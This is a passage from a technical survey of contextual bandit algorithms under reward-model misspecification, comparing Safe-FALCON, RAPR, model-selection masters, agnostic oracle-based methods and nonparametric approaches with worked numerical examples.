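Much of this delay comes from the allowance for FALCON's regret. In this problem K is 2 and ξ is about 6/n, where n is the length of the previous epoch. With the theorem's constant, the allowance is more than 0.25 per round until n reaches about 79,000, which first happens for epoch 18. Until then, even the second check can't reliably detect that the learner always takes action 1, which loses 0.25 per round. A smaller constant would trigger the alarm sooner but weaken the proof that there are no false alarms.

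The noise in the simulation also violates the theorem's requirement that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For normal noise with variance 1, a valid margin around each epoch's average would have to be about twice as wide.

### The alarm responds to lost reward, not to a wrong model

Safe-FALCON checks reward and never tests whether the model fits the data. If a misspecified model ranks the actions correctly, reward stays high and the learner continues to update, whereas the Robust Linear Bandit may discard such a model. The reward check can also detect a bad model that fits its own data perfectly, such as the flat line in the step-function example.

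The alarm can't detect a loss that was there from the beginning. In the 10-action interval problem from the lower bound of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, any policy based on the models loses 0.3 per round. The reward never drops, so the alarm doesn't go off, and going back to an earlier policy wouldn't help anyway. The theorem allows for this loss, which is of order √(KB).

A learner that improves slowly towards a mediocre policy won't set off the alarm either, because the threshold depends on the best reward the learner has achieved, not on the optimal reward, which the learner doesn't know.

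### The costs of going back

After the alarm, the learner never updates its model or reduces its exploration again. Suppose that, in the step-function problem, it returns to the policy from an epoch that used the good fit, 1.5x − 0.25, with γ = 100. The most likely action is then the right one in every context, but inverse gap weighting still takes the wrong one in 4.9% of rounds, so the learner loses 0.024 per round for as long as it runs. That is less than the 0.041 that a learner loses when it pools all its data, and much less than the 0.25 lost in a bad epoch. But the learner would lose nothing if it always took the action its model predicts is best.

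Freezing the policy avoids the problem for later inference that Guo and Xu found with LinUCB, because Safe-FALCON collects all its data after the alarm using one set of known action probabilities.

The learner must also know the estimation error bound ξ in advance, because ξ determines both γ and the alarm threshold. If the assumed ξ is too small, γ rises too fast and the threshold is too strict, so the learner may stop learning even though the model class contains f*. If the assumed ξ is four times too large, γ is halved and the allowance for regret is doubled. Theory provides usable formulas for ξ for finite classes and linear regression, but the general bounds for neural networks are usually too loose to be much use.

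Finally, the contexts and rewards must come from a fixed distribution, since the algorithm compares rewards from different periods. Suppose a news site's visitors click on 5% of the articles it shows in the first month and 3% in the second, when there is less news. The best policy may be the same in both months, but the fall in total reward may set off the alarm, and the learner then goes back to an older policy that explores more. A general rise in click rates can hide the damage from a bad update. Foster and colleagues avoid this restriction by using an online regression oracle.

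### Testing a new model before using it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues left for future work the question of how to keep learning after the alarm. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) partly addresses it with an algorithm called RAPR, which is designed to earn reward during an experiment and to recommend a good policy at the end.

RAPR checks each new model before acting on it. At the end of an epoch, it fits a model to a third of the epoch's data. It uses another third to estimate the reward of every policy in a given set by inverse probability weighting, which doesn't rely on the model. If the two estimates differ too much for any policy, RAPR rejects the update and keeps its current action probabilities for the rest of the experiment. It allows larger differences for policies that had low estimated rewards under earlier models, because it has less data on their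 actions.

This check can prevent the bad update in the step-function example. Suppose the learner takes action 1 in every round with x above 0.5 and in 4% of rounds with x below 0.5. The next fitted line is about 0.61x + 0.51, which lies above 0.5 everywhere, so the new policy would always take action 1, with a predicted average reward of 0.82. Inverse probability weighting counts each observation of action 1 with x below 0.5 twenty-five times and estimates the policy's average reward at about 0.50. With enough data, the learner can detect this difference before it switches to the new policy and loses reward.

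After it rejects an update, RAPR keeps its exploration fixed but still uses new data to choose the policy it finally recommends. It picks the one with the best weighted estimate, after penalizing policies that earlier models rated poorly. The regret of this final policy, relative to the best in the given set, shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even when the reward model is misspecified. The bound on regret during the experiment still contains a term of order √(ωKB)·T, where ω is a setting between 1 and K. At ω = 1 this is the same order as for Safe-FALCON. A larger ω can improve the final policy but reduce reward during the experiment, and the paper proves that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

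### Moving on to a larger model class

The learner can also respond to a failed test by replacing the model class. In *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021) consider a list of increasingly complex classes, at least one of which contains f*. For the step-function problem, the list might start with straight lines and continue with functions that jump once.

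In each epoch, the Mod-IGW algorithm chooses a model by a standard method of model selection, such as comparing errors on validation data. It also tests each model class separately on held-out data from the epoch, and rejects a class that predicts these data clearly worse than the largest class does. The simplest class not yet rejected determines γ, which controls the rate of exploration. When the algorithm rejects a class, it therefore returns to the higher rate of exploration that the next class needs and continues to learn.

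This is a test for a wrong model rather than for lost reward, and it is hard to apply when the learner's own policy makes the model look right. In the step-function problem, once the learner follows a nearly optimal policy, the test can detect the error only from the few rounds in which it explores. Krishnamurthy and Athey account for this possibility with an additional cost. If the simplest correct class has complexity d, the regret bound is

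d² + √(KdT)

up to logarithmic factors. The d² disappears if no policy can make a wrong class appear correct. With d = 100, K = 10 and a million rounds, d² is 10,000 and √(KdT) is about 31,600, ignoring constants. The guarantee requires some class in the list to contain f*, although the list may be infinite. Krishnamurthy and Athey leave changes in the distribution of contexts to future work.

An earlier algorithm, in *Model selection for contextual bandits* (2019), also moves to larger classes. It estimates how much more reward the best policy in a larger linear class would earn than the best in the current one, and switches to the larger class if the difference is large enough. This estimate needs fewer observations than fitting the larger model. According to Krishnamurthy and Athey, the method requires sufficiently varied features, and its regret grows as T^{2/3} rather than √T.

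### Comparing learners that run at the same time

Safe-FALCON compares a learner with its own past performance. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) instead run several learners side by side in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, with one learner choosing the action in each round. Each learner has a regret bound that may not be valid. For example, one learner might use a linear model while another ignores the context.

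The algorithm divides the rounds so that all the learners' regret bounds stay about equal, which gives more rounds to learners with smaller bounds. It also removes any learner whose rewards contradict its bound. Suppose learner A has averaged 0.50 per round over 10,000 rounds, with a regret bound of 1,000. If the bound is valid, the optimal policy earns at most about 0.60 per round, ignoring noise. If learner B has averaged 0.70, A's bound must be wrong, so the algorithm drops A and continues with the other learners, which keep updating their models.

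Pacchiano and colleagues prove that total regret is at most the best valid regret bound times a factor that depends on the set of learners. They also extend the method to linear models with contexts in any order, where a drop in all learners' rewards need not be mistaken for one learner's failure. However, the method must give some rounds to every learner, even those that turn out to be bad. According to Krishnamurthy and Athey, its regret bound grows with at least the square root of the number of classes, while Mod-IGW's grows only with the logarithm. At least one learner must also have a valid bound, so a set of linear learners that all assume realizability offers no protection when the rewards aren't linear.

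## Can exploration be tuned when the size of the error is unknown?

When a bound ε on the reward model's error is known, a learner can compensate by exploring more, which requires a larger confidence bonus in LinUCB and a smaller γ in SquareCB. When ε is unknown, the learner can run several copies of an algorithm, each tuned to a different guess of ε, and use a master algorithm to favour the copies that earn the most reward. For linear models, this gives regret of order d√T + ε√d·T up to logarithms, the same order as when ε is known.

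### A larger bonus in LinUCB

LinUCB's usual bonus allows for noise in past rewards but not for a gap between the linear model and the truth. In an appendix, Lattimore and colleagues add a third term for this gap. Their version takes the action with the highest value of

θ̂·φ(x, a) + α √( φ(x, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x, a) ) + ε Σ_s | φ(x, a)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ_s |

where the sum runs over earlier rounds. The predicted reward is a weighted sum of past rewards, and φ(x, a)ᵀA⁻¹φ_s is the weight on round s. If each past mean reward differs from the best linear model by at most ε, the prediction shifts by at most ε times the total size of these weights, which is the third term.

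In the two-feature counterexample, plain LinUCB keeps taking the worse action because it scores that action at 0 and the better one at −0.07. The third term fixes this by adding 3.0 to the better action's score, so the learner takes it. After the learner has observed that action's reward about 500 times, the action's predicted reward rises above zero even without the added term.

With this change, regret is at most of order d√T log T + εT√(d log T). The second part bounds the sum of the third terms over all rounds. Let u be the square root in the ordinary bonus. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the third term in round t is at most ε√t·u. The squares of u for the chosen actions add up to order d log T, so the third terms add up to at most order εT√(d log T).

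Zanette and colleagues use ε√t·u itself as the extra bonus, which is simpler and slightly larger. For an action the learner has taken in every round, u is about 1/√t, so the extra bonus stays near ε as data accumulates, while plain LinUCB's bonus shrinks to zero.

### A smaller γ in SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin's single-round inequality for SquareCB holds for any true rewards, so misspecification affects only the squared distance between the oracle's predictions and f*. The oracle predicts nearly as well as the best model in F, whose own squared error adds up to at most ε²T. Once the noise averages out, the expected total squared distance is at most Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T, and therefore

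expected regret ≤ 2KT/γ + (γ/4) ( Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T )

The first term is the cost of exploration, and the second is the cost of errors in the predictions. The two are equal at

γ = √( 8KT / ( Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T ) )

and regret is then at most √(2KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + ε√(2K)·T. Under realizability, the best γ keeps growing with T. Under misspecification, it can't exceed √(8K)/ε, so there is a limit to how closely the learner should ever follow its model.

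The table shows how a wrong guess for ε changes the bound when the true ε is 0.05, with 10 actions, a million rounds and Reg_Sq(T) = 100.

| Guess for ε | γ | Exploration term per round | Error term per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 894 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 632 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 175 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 36 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

In the step-function example, ε_T is 0.25 and there are two actions, so the limit on γ is 16. If the learner applies inverse gap weighting to the good fit with γ = 16 and then refits, its new line for action 1 crosses 0.5 at x = 0.43. With γ = 100, the line crosses at x = 0.05. The smaller γ therefore prevents most of the damage from the update, but the learner takes the wrong action in 16% of rounds even while its model is good, which lowers its expected reward by 0.08 per round.

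### Why restarting with a larger guess fails

A common way to handle an unknown setting is to guess it and restart when the guess fails. A learner that doesn't know the number of rounds can tune itself for 1,000, restart with settings for 2,000 if the rounds continue, and keep doubling. This works because the learner can tell when its guess has failed.

Foster and colleagues point out that the same trick is hard to apply to ε, because the observed rewards don't reveal it. If one action's reward departs from the linear model by 0.5 and the learner never takes that action, every observation is the same as it would be if ε were zero. Even a good fit to the data is no evidence that ε is small, as the flat line in the step-function example shows.

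Safe-FALCON's method of watching for drops in reward does not work here either, because contexts can arrive in any order and later ones may offer less reward.

### A master algorithm and thirteen copies

Lattimore and colleagues left open whether a learner needs to know ε, the size of the error, when the available actions change from round to round. Foster and colleagues solved this problem with a master algorithm that chooses among copies of a base algorithm.

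The base algorithm, SquareCB.Lin, extends SquareCB to large action sets in which each action has d features. It chooses the action probabilities that maximise the predicted reward plus 1/γ times the log-determinant of the features' covariance matrix. The determinant is large when the features of the chosen actions vary in every direction, and such data help to estimate every coefficient. The regret bound contains d in place of K, the number of actions in SquareCB's bound.

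With a horizon of a million rounds, the method works as follows:

1. It starts 13 copies of SquareCB.Lin, because log T is 13.8 and the method rounds down. Copy m assumes that ε is e^(−m).
2. In each round, the master picks one copy at random, with probability q_m for copy m.
3. That copy chooses the action, observes the reward and updates its own regression. It weights the observation by γ/q_m, so a copy that rarely gets a turn learns more from each one. The other copies do nothing.
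4. The master is itself a bandit algorithm, with the copies as its actions. It uses the reward to update its probabilities.

Copy m uses the smaller of two values for γ:

√d / e^(−m) and √( dT / (ρ · Reg_Sq(T)) )

where ρ is 1 divided by the lowest probability that the master has given the copy so far. The table shows the grid for d = 10, with Reg_Sq(T) set to d log T and equal probabilities at the start.

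| Copy | Guess for ε | √d / guess | γ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 173 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 469 | 75 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 1,276 | 75 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.00091 to 0.0000061 | 3,468 to 515,000 | 75 |
| 13 | 0.0000023 | 1,400,000 | 75 |

Ten of the 13 copies start with the same γ because a million rounds provide too little data to justify exploring less, whether the guess is 0.018 or much smaller. A shorter grid would be enough for this example.

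The grid can be coarse because a moderately wrong guess adds little to the regret bound. If the guess is off by a factor of c, the main misspecification term in a copy's regret bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. When ε is 0.01, the guess of 0.0067 makes this term only 8% larger than an exact guess would. Neighbouring guesses differ by a factor of e (about 2.7), so the best copy's term is at most 54% larger. A guess off by a factor of ten would make it about five times as large.

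### How the master avoids starving a good copy

A copy that the master rarely picks has little data, so it may earn low rewards even if its guess is right. The master might then pick it even less often and miss what would have been the best copy. In the regret bound, picking a copy rarely multiplies its regret from learning by √ρ, which is 10 if the master's lowest probability for that copy was 1%.

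CORRAL, a 2017 master algorithm by Agarwal and others, compensates for this, and Foster and colleagues designed a simpler master with the same property. Let M be the number of copies and let R be 1.5√(dT · Reg_Sq(T)). Leaving out the expectation signs, their two bounds are

master's regret relative to the copy ≤ 4√(2MT) + (2√M − √ρ) R

copy's own regret ≤ √ρ · R + misspecification term

Adding them gives a bound on the learner's total regret. The two terms with √ρ cancel, so the bound doesn't depend on how rarely the master chose the best copy.

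Setting R requires knowing d, T and Reg_Sq(T) but not ε, because √ρ multiplies only the regret from learning. Most uses of a master don't have this advantage. *Model selection for contextual bandits* considers copies that search policy sets of different sizes. With M copies and a fixed learning rate η, CORRAL's regret relative to a set of N policies is of order M/η + ηTK log N. The best η depends on N, and the learner doesn't know in advance which set it needs.

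*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) faces the same obstacle when an adversary alters some of the rewards. The unknown amount of corruption multiplies the rest of the regret bound, so tuning the original CORRAL requires knowing that amount. A later version of CORRAL doesn't need a known regret bound, but if the best copy has regret c√T, the learner's regret is of order c²√T, so a factor of 10 becomes 100.

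### What the bound requires and what it costs

Foster and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order

√( dT · Reg_Sq(T) · log T ) + ε_T √d · T

For linear models, this bound becomes d√T log T + ε_T√d·T, which matches the lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues up to logarithms. The misspecification term uses the average error ε_T instead of the uniform error ε. If a model is off by at most 1 in 1,000 of a million rounds and exact in the rest, ε_T is at most 0.032, although ε may be 1.

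The theorem requires an online regression oracle. The sequence of contexts and available actions can be arbitrary, but it must be fixed in advance, so it can't depend on what the learner does. A website whose visitors leave after bad recommendations would violate this condition. Only one copy runs in each round, so using 13 copies takes hardly more computation per round than using one. The time per round grows in proportion to the number of available actions.

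Foster and colleagues also give a version for problems where the actions available in a round differ in only a few directions, as articles shown to the same visitor might. It replaces the d outside the oracle's regret with the average number of these directions. The learner doesn't need to know this average.

When ε is unknown, the learner needs a very long run before the guarantee with a master is nearly as good as the guarantee with a known ε. With d = 10, rewards between −1 and 1, and a million rounds, the master's term 2√M·R is 0.40 per round, while the corresponding term for a single copy that knows ε is about 0.04. The master's term falls to 0.055 after 100 million rounds.

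### LinUCB copies and a method without a master

At about the same time, *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano and others, 2020) used a master for the case where contexts are independent draws from one distribution. It runs CORRAL over copies of LinUCB, each with its bonus enlarged for a different guess of ε. It sets CORRAL's learning rate to 1/(d√T), which again doesn't involve ε. The regret bound is d√T + ε√d·T up to logarithms, as in Foster and colleagues' result, but the assumption about contexts is stronger.

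Takemura, Ito and colleagues (2021) use no master algorithm in *A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits*. For K actions per round, they prove a regret bound of √(dT log K) + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors. It was the first bound for an unknown ε to hold with high probability rather than only on average. When K is moderate, its first term is also smaller than d√T. With 100 features and 1,000 actions, √(d log K) is about 26, compared with d = 100.

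Their algorithm is a variant of SupLinUCB. As in DS-OFUL, each regression uses a limited number of rounds, which keeps the shift from misspecification to about ε√d. This bound holds at every level of uncertainty, and the learner doesn't need to know ε. The algorithm may discard the best action at some level, but it keeps another that is nearly as good. *Low-Rank Bandits via Tight Two-to-Infinity Singular Subspace Recovery* (2024) repeats the analysis for independently drawn contexts and uses it to bound the regret of its own algorithm.

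A master can also choose between a learner that uses the features and one that ignores them. *Upper Confidence Bounds for Combining Stochastic Bandits* (2020) does this with LinUCB and ordinary UCB. But no method can have the best regret in both cases. *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* proves that for every algorithm, there is a linear problem with one feature and a problem with K unrelated actions on which its regrets multiply to at least T(K − 1)/e². With a million rounds and 1,000 actions, a learner with regret of 1,000 on the first problem has regret of at least 135,000 on the second, where UCB alone has regret of about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bounds for an unknown ε don't conflict with this result, because they allow regret proportional to T when the model is wrong.

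### Treating random contexts as fixed actions

When contexts are independent draws, *Contexts can be Cheap* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2022) turns the contextual problem into one with a fixed set of actions. The learner can then use phased elimination, which doesn't require knowing the size of the error, ε.

Each coefficient vector θ defines a rule that takes the action with the highest reward predicted by θ. Let g(θ) be the average feature vector of the actions this rule takes. If rewards are linear, the rule's average reward is linear in g(θ), so the learner can treat each rule as a single action with features g(θ).

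In their example with one feature, half the rounds offer actions with features 1 and −1, and the other half offer only the action with feature 1. If θ is positive, the rule always takes the action with feature 1, so g(θ) = 1. If θ is negative, the rule takes the action with feature −1 in half the rounds and the action with feature 1 in the rest, so g(θ) = 0. The contextual problem becomes a choice between two fixed actions with features 1 and 0.

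The learner usually doesn't know the distribution of contexts, so it estimates g from the contexts it has seen and updates the estimate in epochs. The error in this estimate acts as a small extra misspecification. Unlike ε, this error has a known bound, which shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the learner can widen its confidence intervals to allow for it.

With high probability, regret is at most of order d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T when ε is unknown. A learner that knows ε can remove the log T from the second term. The bounds for an unknown ε compare as follows:

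| Method | Contexts and actions | Regret | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master with copies of SquareCB.Lin | Fixed in advance | d√T log T + ε_T√d·T | On average |
| Master with copies of LinUCB | Independent draws | d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithms | On average |
| Variant of SupLinUCB | K actions per round | √(dT log K) + ε√d·T, up to logarithms | High probability |
| Conversion to fixed actions | Independent draws | d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T | High probability |

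The last method's bound has a smaller first term than the first method's bound, but a larger second term. With 10 features and a million rounds, it is lower only when ε is below about 0.0025, ignoring constants.

The conversion is also harder to compute. The learner may need (6T)^d rules, about 6 × 10^67 in this example, to cover all possible coefficients finely enough. Hanna and colleagues show that the learner doesn't have to list them all if it has efficient routines for certain optimisation and regression problems.

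van Erven and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, extend the conversion to rewards that an adversary may change from round to round, while the available actions remain random. They don't need to know the distribution of contexts. The running time of earlier algorithms for this setting grew with the number of actions, which made them impractical for problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

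### Contexts that depend on earlier contexts

Contexts are often not independent. A vehicle's position depends on where it was a second ago, and a user's interests persist from one visit to the next. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, from March 2026, extends the conversion to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where the next context depends on the past only through the current one.

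The rewards from a rule now depend on recent contexts as well as on its long-run average, which biases the learner's estimates. The algorithm reduces this bias by passing each reward to phased elimination only after a delay of about log T/(1 − β) rounds, where β measures how slowly the influence of the chain's past fades. With β = 0.8 and T = one million, the delay is about 70 rounds. With this delay, the contexts that informed the choice of rule are nearly independent of the context in which the learner used it, so the remaining bias is negligible.

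If the learner doesn't know the long-run distribution of contexts, the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − β), which is 2.2 for β = 0.8 and 10 for β = 0.99. When the misspecification is unknown and β is fixed, the bound is of order d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T, the same as for independent contexts.

The paper tests the method on recordings from a 20-minute outdoor experiment in which a vehicle drove repeatedly around an area of about 10,000 square metres. In each round, the learner chose a set of acoustic sensors and earned more reward if they were close to the vehicle. A small neural network supplied the features, and the reward wasn't exactly linear in them. The new algorithms had more regret than LinUCB early on but less by the end. The researchers replayed the recordings in a loop to get enough rounds, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on a new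 route.

This setting assumes that contexts evolve independently of the learner's actions. The assumption is reasonable for a vehicle that doesn't react to the sensors, but it would not hold for the mobile health trial in which each suggestion adds to a person's burden.

For algorithms with an offline oracle, Qin and Zhang relax the assumption that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. The distribution can change over time, as long as no context ever becomes more than A times as likely as it is under some reference distribution. Assuming realizability, regret then grows by a factor of A^{3/2}, or 8 when A is 4. Separately, for contexts from a single distribution, they extend Krishnamurthy and colleagues' guarantee under misspecification from K separate actions to rewards that are approximately linear in d features within each context.

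## What is gained and lost by doing without a reward model?

An agnostic algorithm estimates how much reward each policy in a fixed set would earn and favours those that do well, so it has no reward model that could be wrong. Its regret against the best policy in the set is of order √T, the same rate regression-based algorithms achieve under realizability. But it has to solve a hard classification problem, and the best policy in the set may be poor. A learner can instead ignore the context, estimate rewards separately in small cells of the context space, or fit a richer model class.

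### Estimating the reward of every policy

Inverse probability weighting estimates a policy's average reward from data that other policies collected:

R̂(π) = (1/t) Σ_s r_s · 1{π(x_s) = a_s} / p_s(a_s | x_s)

A round contributes to the estimate only if π would choose the action that was taken. The estimate is right on average for any reward function, provided every action had a positive probability of being taken.

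In the step-function example, a policy that chooses action 1 when x is above a threshold c earns 0.75 − 0.5|c − 0.5| per round. Among the 101 such policies with c = 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, the best has c = 0.5. Straight-line reward models can induce all 101, but least squares can pick a bad one when a good policy has collected the data. The weighted estimates do not have this bias. Data from a nearly optimal policy only make the estimates for other policies noisier.

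The learner can't just follow the policy with the highest estimated reward, because it would stop collecting data on the others. An older algorithm, Exp4, keeps a weight on each of N policies and draws its action according to the weights. With K actions and T rounds, its regret is of order √(KT log N), but each round takes time proportional to N.

### Taming the Monster

*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) achieved nearly the same regret without going through the policies one by one. Its algorithm uses a classification oracle, a routine that takes a list of contexts with a reward for every action and returns the policy in the set with the highest total reward. The title refers to a 2011 algorithm that needed about T⁵ oracle calls, from a paper its own authors called the "monster".

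At the end of each epoch, the algorithm computes a distribution Q over policies. Every action keeps a minimum probability μ, which shrinks as data accumulate. Q must satisfy two conditions:

- The average estimated regret of the policies in Q is at most 200Kμ, so the learner mostly follows policies that look good.
- For every policy π in the set, the average of 1/Q(π(x) | x) over past contexts is at most 2K plus π's estimated regret divided by 100μ. The learner therefore takes π's actions often enough to estimate its reward, and does so most often for promising policies.

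Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that FALCON meets similar conditions automatically through inverse gap weighting. But FALCON estimates each policy's regret from the reward model, which may be wrong, rather than from the weighted rewards used here.

The algorithm finds Q by repeatedly calling the oracle to search for a policy that violates the condition on 1/Q. Each call gives the oracle the weighted rewards plus a bonus for each action proportional to μ/Q(a | x), which is large for actions that Q rarely takes. If the returned policy violates the condition, the algorithm gives it more weight; otherwise, the search ends.

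With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

√( KT ln(TN/δ) ) + K ln(TN/δ)

With 10 actions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the search after a million rounds takes at most about 7,000 oracle calls. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that, in some problems, no distribution over substantially fewer policies satisfies the condition on 1/Q.

### Why exact classification is hard

The theorem assumes that the oracle always finds the best policy, although finding it is intractable in general. It is easy for thresholds on a single variable, because the learner can sort the contexts and check every threshold. But with 20 features and two actions, linear policies can divide 1,000 contexts in about 10⁴⁰ ways. The total reward also changes only when a context crosses the boundary between the actions, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and can't guide a search, whereas the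 squared error of a linear model is smooth and convex, so gradient descent can minimize it.

In practice, people use approximations. Agarwal and colleagues tested one called Online Cover, which updates a small, fixed number of policies after every round. They tested it on 781,265 news documents with 47,152 features, and the learner had to decide whether each document belonged to a certain category.

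| Method | Error rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 14.8% | 17 seconds |
| LinUCB, with features reduced to 1,000 | 12.8% | 59 hours |
| Bagging | 5.9% | 275 seconds |
| Online Cover | 5.3% | 12 seconds |
| Supervised learning, which sees every label | 5.1% | 5.3 seconds |

Online Cover did best with a single policy and a little random exploration, so the test provides little evidence for maintaining a distribution over many policies. This practical version also relies on regression, since its classification oracle used least squares and its reward estimates combined weighting with a reward model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues know of no theoretical guarantee for it.

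### Regret against the best policy in the set

The regret bound for an agnostic algorithm has no misspecification term because it uses a different benchmark. Foster and colleagues point out that it limits regret against the best policy in the set, not against the optimal policy. The regret used elsewhere in the theory is

regret against the best policy in the set + T × (optimal reward − reward of the best policy in the set)

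and the agnostic bound covers only the first part. The table shows both parts for four sets of policies in the step-function example, with a million rounds and δ = 0.05. The last column leaves out the theorem's constant.

| Set of policies | Number of policies | Best reward in the set | Shortfall from the optimal policy | Regret bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 above a threshold | 101 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0065 |
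| Action 1 below a threshold | 101 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0065 |
| Always the same action | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0059 |
| Any choice in each of 20 equal intervals | 1,048,576 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.0078 |

If the thresholds point in the right direction, the learner does much better than one that pools its data and fits straight lines, which loses 0.041 per round. If the designer wrongly assumes that action 1 works better for low x, the learner loses about 0.25 per round, even though the regret bound is exactly the same.

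The policies induced by a class F of reward models can be a good set for an agnostic algorithm to search. If some model in F is within ε of the true rewards everywhere, its induced policy loses at most 2ε per round. Misspecification therefore adds at most 2ε per round to the algorithm's regret, compared with order ε√K for SquareCB. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, these amounts are 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The disagreement-based regression of Amortila and colleagues also avoids the √K factor, but it too is hard to compute.

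*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) proved the first agnostic regret bounds that grow more slowly than √T. After every round, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, calculated using capped weights, minus a penalty for variance. For policies with a fixed number of parameters, regret can be as low as order log² T. This requires any policy that earns nearly as much as the best one in the set to have nearly the same action probabilities as that policy.

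One of the paper's examples has a single context and two actions, and the policies in the set take the better action with a probability between c and 1 − c. Suppose c = 0.05 and the better action earns 0.2 more. After a million rounds, log² T is about 190, but the best policy in the set still takes the worse action 5% of the time, so it earns 0.01 less per round than always taking the better action, or 10,000 less in total. The theory needs a limit like c because it measures differences between policies by the logarithms of their action probabilities, which are infinite for an action that a policy never takes.

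Agnostic algorithms can also handle rewards that change over time, when there is no fixed f* to estimate. Exp4 does this, but for algorithms that use a classification oracle, the best regret bounds were of order T^{2/3} until November 2026. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026) then reduced the order to √(KT log(2N)) · log(2KT) in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*. Because of the extra logarithm, with two actions, 101 policies and both bounds' constants set to 1, the new bound is lower only after about two billion rounds. It also requires an exact oracle and contexts drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can sample separately.

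### Ignoring the context

A learner can also ignore the context and run UCB. This removes any error from modelling how rewards depend on the context, but the learner can then do no better than always playing the best single action.

Doing without a reward model can be better or worse than using a wrong one, depending on the problem. In Guo and Xu's example with contexts −4 and 1, the mean rewards don't depend on the context. UCB would approach the optimal reward of 0.5 per round, while LinUCB earns about 0.292. In the step-function example, the best single action earns 0.5, while a learner that pools its data and fits straight lines eventually earns 0.709 despite its wrong model. LinUCB also beat a context-free algorithm on the Yahoo! front page, although its linear model was probably wrong.

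### Dividing the context space into cells

A learner can keep some personalisation by dividing the context space into cells and running a separate bandit algorithm in each. *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates* (Rigollet and Zeevi, 2010) does this with two actions and UCB. The method still needs an assumption about the rewards, but a much weaker one than linearity. In the simplest case, the assumption is that moving a context by a distance h changes each action's mean reward by at most a constant times h.

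Suppose there are d context variables between 0 and 1 and the cells have width w. Treating all contexts in a cell alike costs order w per round. There are w^{−d} cells, each with about Tw^d rounds, so the regret from learning adds up to order √(KT/w^d). The two costs balance at w = (K/T)^{1/(2+d)}, the width that *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2023) gives as optimal. Regret is then of order T^{(1+d)/(2+d)} for a fixed number of actions. With two actions and a million rounds:

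| Context variables d | Cell width, and order of regret per round | Number of cells | Rounds per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 79 | 12,600 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 710 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 12,000 | 85 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 56,000 | 18 |

With one variable, the method works well even on the step-function example, which violates the smoothness assumption at x = 0.5. Of 79 cells, only the one that contains the jump has no single best action, and the resulting loss is about 0.003 per round. With ten variables, each cell covers a third of each variable's range, and the bound is almost useless, since reducing it to 0.013 would take about 10²³ rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that the running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

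Rigollet and Zeevi prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on d under smoothness alone. Regret grows more slowly if the two actions rarely have nearly equal rewards. For example, if the share of contexts where the rewards differ by less than Δ is at most of order √Δ, regret with ten variables falls from about T^{0.917} to T^{0.875}, and their lower bound matches this rate.

The method in *Nonparametric Stochastic Contextual Bandits* (2018) automatically achieves the rate for a smaller d when the contexts lie near a lower-dimensional surface, and it did better than LinUCB on images of handwritten digits. *Dimension Reduction in Contextual Online Learning via Nonparametric Variable Selection* (2020) lowers regret when only a few of the variables affect the reward. When the learner can change its policy only a few times, the method in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2024)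 starts with wide cells and splits them at each update, which gives nearly the best possible regret.

### Fitting a richer model class

A richer class reduces misspecification but takes more data to fit. In the step-function example under random choice, the best straight line for action 1 has a mean squared error of 0.063, the best cubic 0.035, and the best fifth-degree polynomial 0.024. Noise of variance 1 adds about k/n to the error of a fit with k coefficients and n observations. The line therefore has the lowest total error up to about 73 observations, the cubic from there to about 186, and the fifth-degree polynomial after that.

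A richer class can also make updates less harmful. If the learner takes action 1 in every round above x = 0.5 and in 10% of rounds below, a refitted cubic crosses 0.5 at x = 0.38, and the next induced policy earns 0.692, compared with 0.647 for a refitted line. But no class can replace exploration, because if the learner never takes action 1 below x = 0.5, the true step function and a flat line at 1 fit the data equally well.

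### Choosing the class from data

In supervised learning, a learner can easily choose a class by cross-validation or similar methods. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to study this choice for learners with bandit feedback. The choice is harder with bandit feedback because a richer class requires more exploration. Data that a learner collects while exploring for a simple class may not show whether a richer one would do better.

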